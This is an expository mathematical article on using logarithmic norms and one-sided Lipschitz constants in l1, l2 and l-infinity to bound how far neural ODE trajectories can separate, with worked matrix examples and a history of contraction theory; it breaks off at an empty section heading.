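# Logarithmic norms and non-Euclidean contraction for bounding neural network flows

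## Neural ODEs and the separation of nearby trajectories

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that turns an input into an output by moving a point through space. The input sets the starting position $x(0)$, a neural network $f$ gives the velocity at every position, and the output is the position at a fixed later time $T$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x), \qquad 0 \le t \le T.$$

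Two slightly different inputs start at nearby points, and their trajectories may move apart or closer together. A separation bound is an upper limit on their distance at time $T$, given their initial distance. Guaranteeing that a small change to an image cannot change its label requires such a bound. The classical bound is easy to derive but usually far too large. A better bound uses the logarithmic norm, which is computed from a matrix and, unlike an ordinary norm, can be negative.

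### The model and its Jacobian

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues made these models popular with *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). Their starting point was the residual network, a deep network in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. With a step size $h$ in front of the correction, a layer computes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,f(x_k),$$

which is Euler's method for solving a differential equation: follow the current velocity in a straight line for a time $h$, then evaluate the velocity again. If $h = T/N$, the number of steps $N$ is the depth of the network, and more layers with smaller steps approach a continuous motion. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks with an ODE solver and got a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for the residual network, with 0.22 million parameters instead of 0.60 million.

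The analogy has a limit. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) presents neural ODEs as the continuous limit of residual networks, but a particular trained residual network need not lie close to any neural ODE. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a tight bound on the gap between the two, and that bound does not go to zero with depth unless the layers vary smoothly from one to the next. So a guarantee for a neural ODE passes to a residual network only after someone has bounded the gap. The difficulty is milder when every step uses the same weights, as in the model that De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, take as their main case:

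$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(Ax + b).$$

Here $x$ has $n$ coordinates, $A$ is an $n \times n$ weight matrix, $b$ is a bias vector, and the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. The flow of the model is the map from the starting state $x(0)$ to the state $x(T)$.

The rest of this section mainly concerns two activations. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(u)$, has derivative $1 - \tanh^2(u)$, which equals 1 at $u = 0$ and falls towards 0 on both sides. The rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$, has slope 0 for negative $u$ and slope 1 for positive $u$, with a kink at zero. Both have slopes in the interval $[0, 1]$. De Marinis and colleagues require slopes in $[m, 1]$ with $m > 0$. A slight modification of the activation achieves this, such as giving ReLU a slope of 0.1 for negative $u$.

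What happens to two nearby trajectories depends on how the velocity changes from one position to the next, that is, on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$. The $i$-th component of the velocity is $\sigma(u_i)$ with $u_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j + b_i$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} = \sigma'(u_i)\,a_{ij}.$$

Each row of $A$ therefore gets multiplied by one slope. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix with the slopes $\sigma'(u_1), \dots, \sigma'(u_n)$ on its diagonal, the Jacobian is $DA$. The slope matrix $D$ changes as the state moves, while $A$ stays put. (At a ReLU kink the slope does not exist, but for a layer with no zero rows in $A$ the kinks fill no volume, and the bounds survive them.)

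A small example makes this concrete. Take as weight matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 2 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0.$$

At the state $x = (0, 1)$, the layer's input is $Rx = (1, -3)$. The tanh slopes there are about 0.42 and 0.01, so the Jacobian has rows $(-0.84, 0.42)$ and $(0.02, -0.03)$. With ReLU, the slopes are 1 and 0, and the rows are $(-2, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The second neuron is then off, so small changes in the state do not affect its velocity. At $x = 0$, both tanh slopes are 1 and the Jacobian is $R$. A bound for all trajectories must hold for every slope matrix $D$ that can occur along them.

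### Measuring distance

Distance needs a norm. Three are in common use, and each induces a norm on matrices, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector:

$$\|A\| = \max_{\|x\| = 1} \|Ax\|.$$

| Norm | Length of a vector $x$ | Induced norm of a matrix $A$ | Value for $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | sum of the absolute values of the coordinates | largest column sum of absolute values | 4 |
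| $\ell_2$ (Euclidean) | square root of the sum of squares | square root of the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$ | about 4.13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest absolute value of a coordinate | largest row sum of absolute values | 5 |

In finite dimensions, a bound in one norm always gives a bound in another, up to a constant factor, but that factor grows with the dimension. If an attacker can change each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by up to $\varepsilon$, the total change is at most $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_\infty$ but can reach $28\varepsilon$ in $\ell_2$, because $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Bullo (2023) illustrates the effect of dimension by comparing volumes. Suppose a system can tolerate an error of up to 1 in every coordinate, so that the safe set is a cube. A Euclidean analysis certifies only the ball inscribed in the cube, and the ball's share of the volume shrinks faster than any exponential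 in the dimension. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only a quarter of one percent of the cube. This is one reason to want bounds in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ as well as in the Euclidean norm, which much of the classical theory uses.

### Three perturbations and one constant

The obvious perturbation is a change to the input, caused by sensor noise or an adversarial attack. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier get it wrong. The trajectories from the original and changed inputs obey the same differential equation and differ only in where they start.

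The vector field itself may also be wrong, as when a network has learned only an approximation of the dynamics of a physical system such as a vehicle. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, compute formal bounds on that error and treat it as a bounded disturbance on the learned dynamics. The true and learned trajectories may start at the same point, but the error pushes them apart at every moment.

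Finally, numerical solvers only approximate the flow, because they take finite steps and make a small error in each. Chen and colleagues use solvers that adapt their steps to keep the result approximately within a chosen tolerance of the true solution, and they suggest training at high accuracy and loosening the tolerance afterwards to save time. Taking fixed steps with Euler's method gives a residual network again. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) uses the classical error theorem for this method to bound the distance between the network and its neural ODE, and notes that higher-order methods allow tighter bounds.

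These errors enter at different times, but once one is there, the flow carries it forward and stretches or shrinks it just as it would a change in the input. So the central task is to find a constant $C$ such that any two trajectories $x_1$ and $x_2$ satisfy

$$\|x_1(T) - x_2(T)\| \le C\,\|x_1(0) - x_2(0)\|.$$

Suppose a classifier computes its label from $x(T)$, and the label is the same for every state within distance $\rho$ of $x(T)$. Then no change to the input smaller than $\rho/C$ can alter the label. This protected radius is a hundredth of the output margin $\rho$ when $C = 100$, equal to it when $C = 1$, and larger when $C < 1$. But $C$ is only an upper bound, and the true separation may be much smaller, so a large $C$ is not evidence that the network is fragile.

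De Marinis and colleagues aim for a constant $C$ somewhat above 1. They warn that requiring $C < 1$ can badly reduce a classifier's accuracy on test images, because classes whose inputs lie close together then have to stay close together.

Could one do without the constant? De Marinis and colleagues recount an argument from 2020 that neural ODEs are robust by nature, because trajectories of a differential equation never cross, so that a trajectory starting between two others stays between them. In one dimension that is right. In two or more dimensions a trajectory can go around its neighbours, and the argument puts no number on how far it goes. Nor is it enough to know that all trajectories end up in the same place. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) points out that convergent trajectories can be arbitrarily far apart at a finite time, and a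 neural ODE stops at a finite time. The linear system

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + 20x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2$$

shows how (the subscripts here number coordinates). Every solution decays to zero. But the solution that starts at $(0, 1)$ has first coordinate $20te^{-t}$, which is about 7.4 at $t = 1$. Two inputs that differ by $(0, 1)$ are more than seven times further apart when the output is due.

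### Grönwall's bound

The classical way to get a $C$ uses the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the vector field, the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$. For $f(x) = \sigma(Ax + b)$ it is easy to bound. The slopes of $\sigma$ never exceed 1, so applying $\sigma$ cannot increase the difference in any coordinate, and $L \le \|A\|$ in each of the three norms.

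Write $d(t) = \|x_1(t) - x_2(t)\|$ for the distance between two trajectories. Each trajectory is its starting point plus the integral of its velocity. Subtracting one from the other and taking norms gives

$$d(t) \le d(0) + L\int_0^t d(s)\,ds.$$

Call the right-hand side $U(t)$. Its derivative is $L\,d(t)$, which is at most $L\,U(t)$. Hence the derivative of $U(t)e^{-Lt}$ is never positive, the product never exceeds its starting value $d(0)$, and

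$$d(T) \le U(T) \le e^{LT}\,d(0).$$

So $C = e^{LT}$ works. Thomas Hakon Grönwall proved the inequality behind this step in 1919. If the vector field also has an error of at most $r$ at all times, the same reasoning adds a term $r\,(e^{LT} - 1)/L$ to the bound for $L > 0$.

For the tanh layer with weight matrix $R$ and $b = 0$, the Jacobian at the origin is $R$, so $L$ is exactly $\|R\|$. With $T = 1$, the constant is $e^4 \approx 55$ in $\ell_1$, about 62 in $\ell_2$ and $e^5 \approx 148$ in $\ell_\infty$. These values may be much too large, because Grönwall's bound ignores the negative diagonal of $R$, which means that each coordinate, taken alone, decays towards zero.

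The Lipschitz bound is much too large even for the simple equation $dx/dt = -x$. Every solution is $x(0)e^{-t}$, so the distance between any two solutions is multiplied by $e^{-T}$ by time $T$. The Lipschitz constant of $-x$ is 1, so the bound on this factor is $e^{T}$. At $T = 5$, the bound allows the distance to grow by a factor of 148, but the distance has shrunk to less than a hundredth of its initial value. The bound is too large by a factor of $e^{2T}$, which is about 22,000 at $T = 5$.

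The bound $e^{LT}$ cannot be improved using $L$ alone, because $dx/dt = +x$ has the same Lipschitz constant as $dx/dt = -x$, and its distances do grow as $e^{T}$. In general, $f$ and $-f$ have the same $L$, and $-f$ describes the same motion run backwards in time, so a bound that depends only on $L$ must also cover the reversed motion, in which shrinking distances grow. Since $L$ is never negative, $e^{LT}$ is never below 1, and the method cannot certify shrinking for any network. The logarithmic norm avoids this limitation because it can be negative. For a matrix $A$, it is the rate at which $\|I + hA\|$ grows as $h$ increases from 0, and for $-I$, the Jacobian of $-x$, it equals $-1$. *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) notes that the exponential based on the ordinary norm increases with time, while the one based on the logarithmic norm can decay.

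### How the better bound came about

The idea comes from work in numerical analysis on the last of the three perturbations. In 1958 Germund Dahlquist, in a doctoral thesis in Stockholm, and Sergei Lozinskii, in a Russian journal article, independently introduced the logarithmic norm to bound the errors of numerical methods for differential equations. *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* (Söderlind, 2006) describes Dahlquist's tools as differential inequalities that distinguish forward from reverse time, a distinction the Lipschitz constant does not make. In 1972 Charles Desoer and Hiromasa Haneda used the same quantity, under the name "measure of a matrix", to analyse computer algorithms for electrical circuits. Both names are still in use.

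In *Stability analysis of dynamical neural networks*, Fang and Kincaid (1996) used the matrix measure to derive testable conditions under which a continuous-time network converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium. Their networks were recurrent models such as the Hopfield network, in which the state decays by itself while the neurons drive one another. They studied whether the network comes to rest, not how it responds to a disturbed input. In 2001, Qiao, Peng and Xu extended the approach in *Nonlinear measures* by defining a measure for the nonlinear map itself, which they used to estimate how fast Hopfield-type networks converge.

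In 1998, Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine brought the subject into control engineering under the name contraction theory. They shifted attention from the distance to an equilibrium to the distance between any two trajectories, which is what matters for a neural ODE. Their conditions were Euclidean, but over the following two decades people working on gene transcription, traffic and chemical reactions found that the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms suited their systems better. The theory for those norms stayed patchy until *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo, 2021) showed that tests on the Jacobian and tests on the vector field are equivalent in any norm.

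Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, then developed the theory for recurrent networks, including those with kinked activations such as ReLU, and found closed-form expressions for the worst case over all slope matrices. More recent work treats the constant as a design target. De Marinis and colleagues alter trained weight matrices as little as possible to reach a chosen Euclidean bound, and *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) develops conditions on a neural network vector field under which distances between trajectories in $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ never grow.

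## Logarithmic norms and one-sided Lipschitz constants

The logarithmic norm comes from asking how much one short step of the motion can stretch a vector. For the linear system $dx/dt = Ax$, an Euler step of length $h$ moves $x$ to $(I + hA)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so $\|I + hA\|$ is the largest possible stretch factor. Subtracting 1 gives the relative growth, dividing by $h$ turns it into a rate, and letting $h$ fall to 0 gives the logarithmic norm:

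$$\mu(A) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hA\| - 1}{h}.$$

The quotient is negative whenever the step shortens every vector, which is why $\mu(A)$, unlike a norm, can be negative.

*Regular Pairings for Non-quadratic Lyapunov Functions and Contraction Analysis* (Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2024) points out that the limit always exists because norms are convex. By convexity, the quotient never rises as $h$ falls, and the triangle inequality keeps it at or above $-\|A\|$. The quotient is therefore at least $\mu(A)$ for every $h$, so $\mu(A)$ is negative if $\|I + hA\| < 1$ for even one step length $h$. As $h$ grows, the quotient rises towards $\|A\|$. For the example matrix $R$ with rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the quotient equals the logarithmic norm, $-1$, for every $h$ up to $1/3$, then rises to 3 at $h = 1$ and 4.8 at $h = 10$, approaching the ordinary norm, 5.

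### Formulas for the three norms

In $\ell_\infty$ the induced norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. Row $i$ of $I + hA$ has diagonal entry $1 + ha_{ii}$ and off-diagonal entries $ha_{ij}$, so

$$\|I + hA\|_\infty = \max_i \Big( |1 + ha_{ii}| + h\sum_{j \ne i} |a_{ij}| \Big).$$

Once $h$ is small, $1 + ha_{ii}$ is positive and its absolute value bars can go. The 1 is then common to all rows. Subtracting it and dividing by $h$ leaves

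$$\mu_\infty(A) = \max_i \Big( a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} |a_{ij}| \Big).$$

The diagonal entry keeps its sign, and this is the whole difference from $\|A\|_\infty$. The $\ell_1$ norm of a matrix is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of its transpose, so the same formula holds with columns in place of rows:

$$\mu_1(A) = \max_j \Big( a_{jj} + \sum_{i \ne j} |a_{ij}| \Big).$$

The Euclidean norm of a matrix $M$ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $M^\top M$. With $M = I + hA$,

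$$M^\top M = I + h(A + A^\top) + h^2A^\top A,$$

whose largest eigenvalue is $1 + h\lambda_{\max}(A + A^\top)$ up to terms of order $h^2$. Taking the square root halves the term in $h$, and the limit is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $A$:

$$\mu_2(A) = \lambda_{\max}\Big( \frac{A + A^\top}{2} \Big).$$

For $R$, the row values are $-2 + 1 = -1$ and $-3 + 2 = -1$. The column values are $-2 + 2 = 0$ and $-3 + 1 = -2$. The symmetric part has rows $(-2, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -3)$ and eigenvalues $-2.5 \pm \sqrt{2.5}$. The larger eigenvalue is about $-0.919$.

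| Norm | Ordinary norm of $R$ | Logarithmic norm of $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 4 | 0 |
| $\ell_2$ | about 4.13 | about −0.919 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | −1 |

The logarithmic norm reverses the order in which Grönwall's bound ranked the three norms for $R$, so $\ell_\infty$ moves from worst to best. In $\ell_1$, the logarithmic norm shows only that distances under $dx/dt = Rx$ do not grow, while in the other two norms it shows that they shrink.

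Which norm gives the smallest logarithmic norm depends on the matrix. *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* includes a $6 \times 6$ example where $\ell_1$ does, with $\mu_1 = -4.5$, $\mu_2 = -4.24$ and $\mu_\infty = -3$. In their work on recurrent networks, Davydov and colleagues use the matrix with rows $(-1, -1)$ and $(2, -1)$, for which $\mu_2 = -0.5$ but $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\infty$ both equal 1. Its off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, so they partly cancel in the symmetric part, but not in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ formulas, which take their absolute values.

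By the $\ell_\infty$ formula, $\mu_\infty(A)$ is negative exactly when every diagonal entry of $A$ is negative and exceeds in absolute value the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row (strict row diagonal dominance). Row $i$ of a weight matrix holds the weights into neuron $i$, so each neuron must inhibit itself more strongly than all the others together can drive it. For $\ell_1$, the same condition applies to the columns, which hold the weights out of each neuron. If no entry of $A$ is negative, then $\mu_\infty(A) = \|A\|_\infty$ and $\mu_1(A) = \|A\|_1$, so the logarithmic norm gives no tighter bound than the ordinary norm.

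### Properties

Several rules make $\mu$ easy to work with, and most of them take a line to prove. Scaling by a number $\gamma \ge 0$ gives $\mu(\gamma A) = \gamma\mu(A)$. Negative factors do not come out in this way, because they exchange growth for decay: $\mu_\infty(R) = -1$, but $\mu_\infty(-R) = 5$. Adding a multiple of the identity shifts the value exactly,

$$\mu(A + \gamma I) = \mu(A) + \gamma,$$

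for any real $\gamma$. A recurrent model with an extra term $-x$ in its velocity therefore has a logarithmic norm lower by exactly 1.

For two matrices, write the step for the sum as an average of two steps of double length:

$$I + h(A + B) = \tfrac12(I + 2hA) + \tfrac12(I + 2hB).$$

Taking norms, subtracting 1 and dividing by $h$ gives, in the limit,

$$\mu(A + B) \le \mu(A) + \mu(B).$$

This is subadditivity. Together with the scaling rule it makes $\mu$ convex: for $0 \le \theta \le 1$,

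$$\mu\big(\theta A + (1 - \theta)B\big) \le \theta\mu(A) + (1 - \theta)\mu(B).$$

So mixing matrices never gives a value above the largest of the values that went in. A convex function on a box of matrices takes its maximum at a corner, which is what makes the worst case over slope matrices a finite problem. The inequality also extends from finite mixtures to integrals. Backes, Dragičević and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Lipschitz Shadowing for Ordinary Differential Equations*, prove this by applying subadditivity and the scaling rule to the sums that approximate the integral:

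$$\mu\Big( \int_0^1 M(s)\,ds \Big) \le \int_0^1 \mu(M(s))\,ds.$$

The triangle inequality gives $1 - h\|A\| \le \|I + hA\| \le 1 + h\|A\|$, hence

$$-\|A\| \le \mu(A) \le \|A\|.$$

The logarithmic norm satisfies $\mu(A) \le \|A\|$, so it bounds the growth rate at least as tightly as the ordinary norm does. Combining this inequality with subadditivity yields $|\mu(A) - \mu(B)| \le \|A - B\|$. For example, if rounding a network's weight matrix introduces an error of norm 0.01, the matrix's logarithmic norm changes by at most 0.01.

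The last property concerns eigenvalues. Suppose $Av = \lambda v$. Then $(I + hA)v = (1 + h\lambda)v$, so $\|I + hA\| \ge |1 + h\lambda|$, and the right-hand side is $1 + h\,\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda$ up to terms of order $h^2$. (For complex $\lambda$ the vector $v$ is complex too, but allowing complex vectors does not change the induced norm in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$.) Since this holds for every eigenvalue,

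$$\alpha(A) \le \mu(A),$$

where $\alpha(A)$, the spectral abscissa, is the largest real part among the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $R$ are $-1$ and $-4$, so $\alpha(R) = -1$. No choice of norm can bring the logarithmic norm of $R$ below $-1$, and the plain $\ell_\infty$ norm already reaches it.

The logarithmic norm $\mu$ can be much larger than the spectral abscissa $\alpha$. The matrix with rows $(-1, 20)$ and $(0, -1)$ has both eigenvalues equal to $-1$, but its logarithmic norm is 9 in $\ell_2$ and 19 in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. All solutions of the corresponding linear system eventually decay, but some first grow more than sevenfold. The spectral abscissa gives the long-run growth rate, whereas $\mu$ gives the fastest possible growth rate at the first instant.

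Unlike ordinary norms, which satisfy $\|AB\| \le \|A\|\,\|B\|$, logarithmic norms have no such rule for products. So a bound on $\mu(A)$ alone does not bound $\mu(DA)$, where $DA$ is the Jacobian of a layer.

### The one-sided Lipschitz constant

A neural ODE is not linear, and its two trajectories $x_1$ and $x_2$ pass through states with different Jacobians. In the Euclidean norm, the growth of their distance still has a simple expression. Let $w = x_1 - x_2$ be the separation and $v = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ the difference in velocity. Differentiating the squared distance gives

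$$\frac12\,\frac{d}{dt}\|w\|_2^2 = v^\top w.$$

Only the part of the velocity difference that points along the separation changes the distance. The one-sided Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $c$ for which

$$\big(f(x) - f(y)\big)^\top (x - y) \le c\,\|x - y\|_2^2$$

for all states $x$ and $y$ in the region of interest. The ordinary Lipschitz constant $L$ also counts sideways motion, so $c \le L$. In the rotation $f(x) = (-x_2, x_1)$, where the subscripts number coordinates, the velocity difference is always perpendicular to the separation. Here $L = 1$ but $c = 0$, and distances indeed stay constant.

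In one dimension, the one-sided Lipschitz condition bounds the slope of $f$ from above but not from below, hence the name. The function $-x^3$ has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line because its slope is unbounded, but the slope is never positive, so its one-sided constant is 0. The slope of $f(x) = \tanh(-2x)$ rises from $-2$ at the origin towards 0 as $|x|$ grows, so its Lipschitz constant is $L = 2$ and its one-sided constant is $c = 0$.

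This condition appears in the literature under other names. Davydov and Bullo (2024) count eight identical or very similar notions, including uniformly decreasing maps, dissipative Lipschitz maps, and the negative nonlinear measure from work on Hopfield-type networks.

### Pairings for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms

No inner product generates the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so $v^\top w$ needs a substitute. In their general theory for non-Euclidean norms, Davydov and colleagues introduced one under the name weak pairing. It assigns a number $\langle v, w \rangle$ to two vectors and keeps just enough of the rules of an inner product:

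- it is subadditive in its first argument, $\langle v_1 + v_2, w \rangle \le \langle v_1, w \rangle + \langle v_2, w \rangle$;
- a factor $\gamma \ge 0$ in either argument comes out, and changing the sign of both arguments changes nothing;
- $\langle w, w \rangle = \|w\|^2$, which is positive unless $w = 0$;
- the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $|\langle v, w \rangle| \le \|v\|\,\|w\|$ holds.

The definition does not require symmetry or full linearity. The original version also required continuity in the first argument, but Proskurnikov and Bullo showed that this follows from the other conditions.

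The pairings for the two norms come from the rate at which each norm changes. The $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the coordinate gaps $|w_i|$. A nonzero gap changes at the rate $\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,v_i$, where $\mathrm{sign}$ is $1$, $-1$ or $0$, and adding these rates gives the sign pairing. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest gap, so only the coordinates with that gap matter. If two states differ by $(3, -1)$, the second coordinate has no effect on the distance until the gaps are equal. When several coordinates tie, the distance changes at the largest of their rates, which gives the max pairing.

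| Norm | Pairing $\langle v, w \rangle$ |
|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\sum_i v_i w_i$ |
| $\ell_1$ (sign pairing) | $\lVert w \rVert_1 \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,v_i$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ (max pairing) | largest $v_i w_i$ among the coordinates $i$ where $\lvert w_i \rvert = \lVert w \rVert_\infty$ |

In each row the pairing equals $\|w\|$ times the rate of change of $\|w\|$ when $w$ moves with velocity $v$. For the sign pairing this may fail at instants when a coordinate of $w$ passes through zero, because $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$ leaves out a gap that is just opening. Such instants take up no time in total, so they do not affect the accumulated growth. The definition of the one-sided Lipschitz constant now carries over word for word: it is the smallest $c$ such that

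$$\langle f(x) - f(y),\, x - y \rangle \le c\,\|x - y\|^2$$

for all $x$ and $y$ in the region. Written out for $\ell_1$, the condition is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(x_i - y_i)\big(f_i(x) - f_i(y)\big) \le c\,\|x - y\|_1.$$

### Lumer's equality

For a linear field $f(x) = Ax$, the one-sided constant should agree with the logarithmic norm, and it does. Lumer's equality states that

$$\mu(A) = \sup_{w \ne 0} \frac{\langle Aw, w \rangle}{\|w\|^2}.$$

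In $\ell_2$ this is the standard fact that the largest value of $w^\top Aw/\|w\|_2^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $A$. Günter Lumer found the general version while extending operator theory from inner product spaces to general normed spaces. Lumer's pairings were linear in the first argument, and Davydov and colleagues extended the equality to weak pairings. Their extension also assumes Deimling's inequality, which bounds $\langle v, w \rangle$ above by $\|w\|$ times the rate at which $\|w + hv\|$ grows as $h$ rises from 0. The sign and max pairings satisfy this inequality.

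With that assumption, one half of the proof is immediate. The norm of $w + hAw = (I + hA)w$ grows at a rate of at most $\mu(A)\|w\|$, so $\langle Aw, w \rangle \le \mu(A)\|w\|^2$. For the other half, let $s$ be the supremum on the right of Lumer's equality. Cauchy–Schwarz and subadditivity give

$$\|(I - hA)w\| \ge (1 - hs)\|w\|,$$

so for small $h$ the inverse of $I - hA$ has norm at most $1/(1 - hs)$. This inverse differs from $I + hA$ only by terms of order $h^2$. Hence $\|I + hA\| \le 1 + hs$ up to terms of order $h^2$, and $\mu(A) \le s$.

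The matrix $R$ shows why the equality has a supremum and not a maximum. In the $\ell_1$ norm with $w = (1, 0)$, we have $Rw = (-2, 2)$. The second coordinate of $w$ is zero, so the sign pairing omits the second coordinate of $Rw$ and gives the quotient $-2$. But the true growth rate is 0, since the first gap closes at rate 2 while the second opens at rate 2. For $w = (1, \varepsilon)$ with small $\varepsilon > 0$, the quotient is $-2\varepsilon/(1 + \varepsilon)$, which approaches 0 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks without reaching it. The supremum is 0, in agreement with $\mu_1(R) = 0$.

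Proskurnikov and Bullo proved that Lumer's equality, which concerns matrices, is equivalent to the formula for the rate of change of a norm, which concerns curves, so a weak pairing has either both properties or neither. They call a pairing that has both regular. Checking one property is therefore enough to justify using both.

### From pairs of states to Jacobians

The definition of $c$ compares all pairs of states, which is awkward to check for a network with many coordinates. When $f$ is continuously differentiable and the region is convex, single states suffice. With $J(x)$ for the Jacobian at $x$,

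$$c = \sup_x \mu(J(x)).$$

To see that the left side is no larger than the right, join $x$ and $y$ by a straight segment and integrate the Jacobian along it:

$$f(x) - f(y) = M(x - y), \qquad M = \int_0^1 J\big(y + s(x - y)\big)\,ds.$$

The matrix $M$ is an average of Jacobians, so by convexity $\mu(M)$ is at most the largest $\mu(J)$ on the segment. Lumer's equality applied to $M$ then gives

$$\langle M(x - y), x - y \rangle \le \mu(M)\,\|x - y\|^2,$$

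which is the one-sided condition with the supremum of $\mu(J)$ as the constant.

Conversely, suppose the one-sided condition holds with some $c$. Applying it to the states $y + hv$ and $y$, dividing by $h^2$ and letting $h$ fall to 0 gives $\langle J(y)v, v \rangle \le c\,\|v\|^2$ for every direction $v$. Then $\mu(J(y)) \le c$ by Lumer's equality.

The identity also implies that $c$ depends only on the norm. Different weak pairings can belong to the same norm, but they all give the same $c$ because the right-hand side contains no pairing.

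The region must be convex so that it contains the segment from $x$ to $y$, which the argument uses. Aminzare and Sontag (2014), in *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems*, give a weaker statement for connected regions, where the supremum of $\mu(J)$ is only a lower bound on the constant. In a horseshoe-shaped region, for instance, $f$ can change gradually along the horseshoe and still differ greatly between two nearby points on either side of the narrow opening. Their version of the constant applies the definition of $\mu$ to the vector field, replacing $\|I + hA\|$ with the Lipschitz constant of the map $x \mapsto x + hf(x)$. On convex regions it gives the same number.

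### ReLU and other kinks

A ReLU network is not continuously differentiable. In the layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Rx)$, the first neuron has zero input wherever $x_2 = 2x_1$, so the Jacobian generally does not exist on that line. The one-sided condition still makes sense because it contains no derivatives, but the formula with Jacobians needs a new proof.

In their work on recurrent networks, Davydov and colleagues supplied it for every locally Lipschitz $f$, meaning that around each state there is a neighbourhood on which $f$ has a finite Lipschitz constant. All networks built from finite weights and tanh or ReLU activations qualify. The theorem states that on an open convex region the following two conditions are equivalent, for any number $c$:

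- the one-sided Lipschitz constant of $f$ is at most $c$;
- $\mu(J(x)) \le c$ for almost every $x$, that is, for all $x$ outside a set of zero volume.

The constant is therefore the essential supremum of $\mu(J(x))$, the smallest number that $\mu(J(x))$ exceeds only on a set of zero volume. The second condition makes sense because a locally Lipschitz function has a Jacobian almost everywhere, by Rademacher's theorem.

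The previous proof breaks down on the kink, even though the kink has no volume. If two states both lie on the line $x_2 = 2x_1$, the whole segment between them runs along the kink. The Jacobian may not exist anywhere on that segment, so the proof may have nothing to integrate or average there.

Clarke's generalized Jacobian extends the Jacobian to states where $f$ is not differentiable. At a state $x$, it consists of all limits of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable states approaching $x$, together with all convex combinations of these limits. For the single function $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ at $u = 0$, the limits are 0 from the left and 1 from the right, so the generalized derivative is the interval $[0, 1]$. For the layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Rx)$ at the origin, where both neurons are at their kinks, it consists of all matrices $DR$ with slopes between 0 and 1. The generalized Jacobian stays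 the same if the sequences must also avoid a given set of zero volume, so when $\mu(J) \le c$ holds almost everywhere, one can use only states where it holds.

A mean value theorem then replaces the integral. For any $x$ and $y$ in the region there is a matrix $M$ with

$$f(x) - f(y) = M(x - y),$$

where $M$ is a mixture of generalized Jacobians from points on the segment. The bound passes to $M$ in two steps. Limits preserve $\mu \le c$ because $\mu$ is continuous, and mixtures preserve it because $\mu$ is convex. Lumer's equality finishes the argument as in the smooth case. The converse is also unchanged, since it needs only one state at a time and can use a state where the Jacobian exists.

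Away from the kinks, every slope in a ReLU layer with $n$ neurons is 0 or 1, which leaves at most $2^n$ Jacobians to examine, one for each pattern of neurons that are on and off. The logarithmic norm is $\mu(A)$ when all neurons are on, and it can be larger for other patterns. At $x = (0, 1)$, where the second neuron of $\mathrm{ReLU}(Rx)$ is off, the Jacobian has rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. Its logarithmic norm is 1 in $\ell_1$, about 0.118 in $\ell_2$ and 0 in $\ell_\infty$, all higher than the values for $R$. So although $R$ has negative logarithmic norms in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, the ReLU layer built from it is not contracting in any of the three norms.

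## From the constant to a bound on separation over time

The one-sided Lipschitz constant $c$ limits how fast the distance between two trajectories can grow at any one moment. Accumulated over time, that limit becomes

$$\|x_1(t) - x_2(t)\| \le e^{ct}\,\|x_1(0) - x_2(0)\|.$$

This is Grönwall's bound with $c$ in place of the ordinary Lipschitz constant $L$, so a negative $c$ certifies shrinking.

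### The growth inequality

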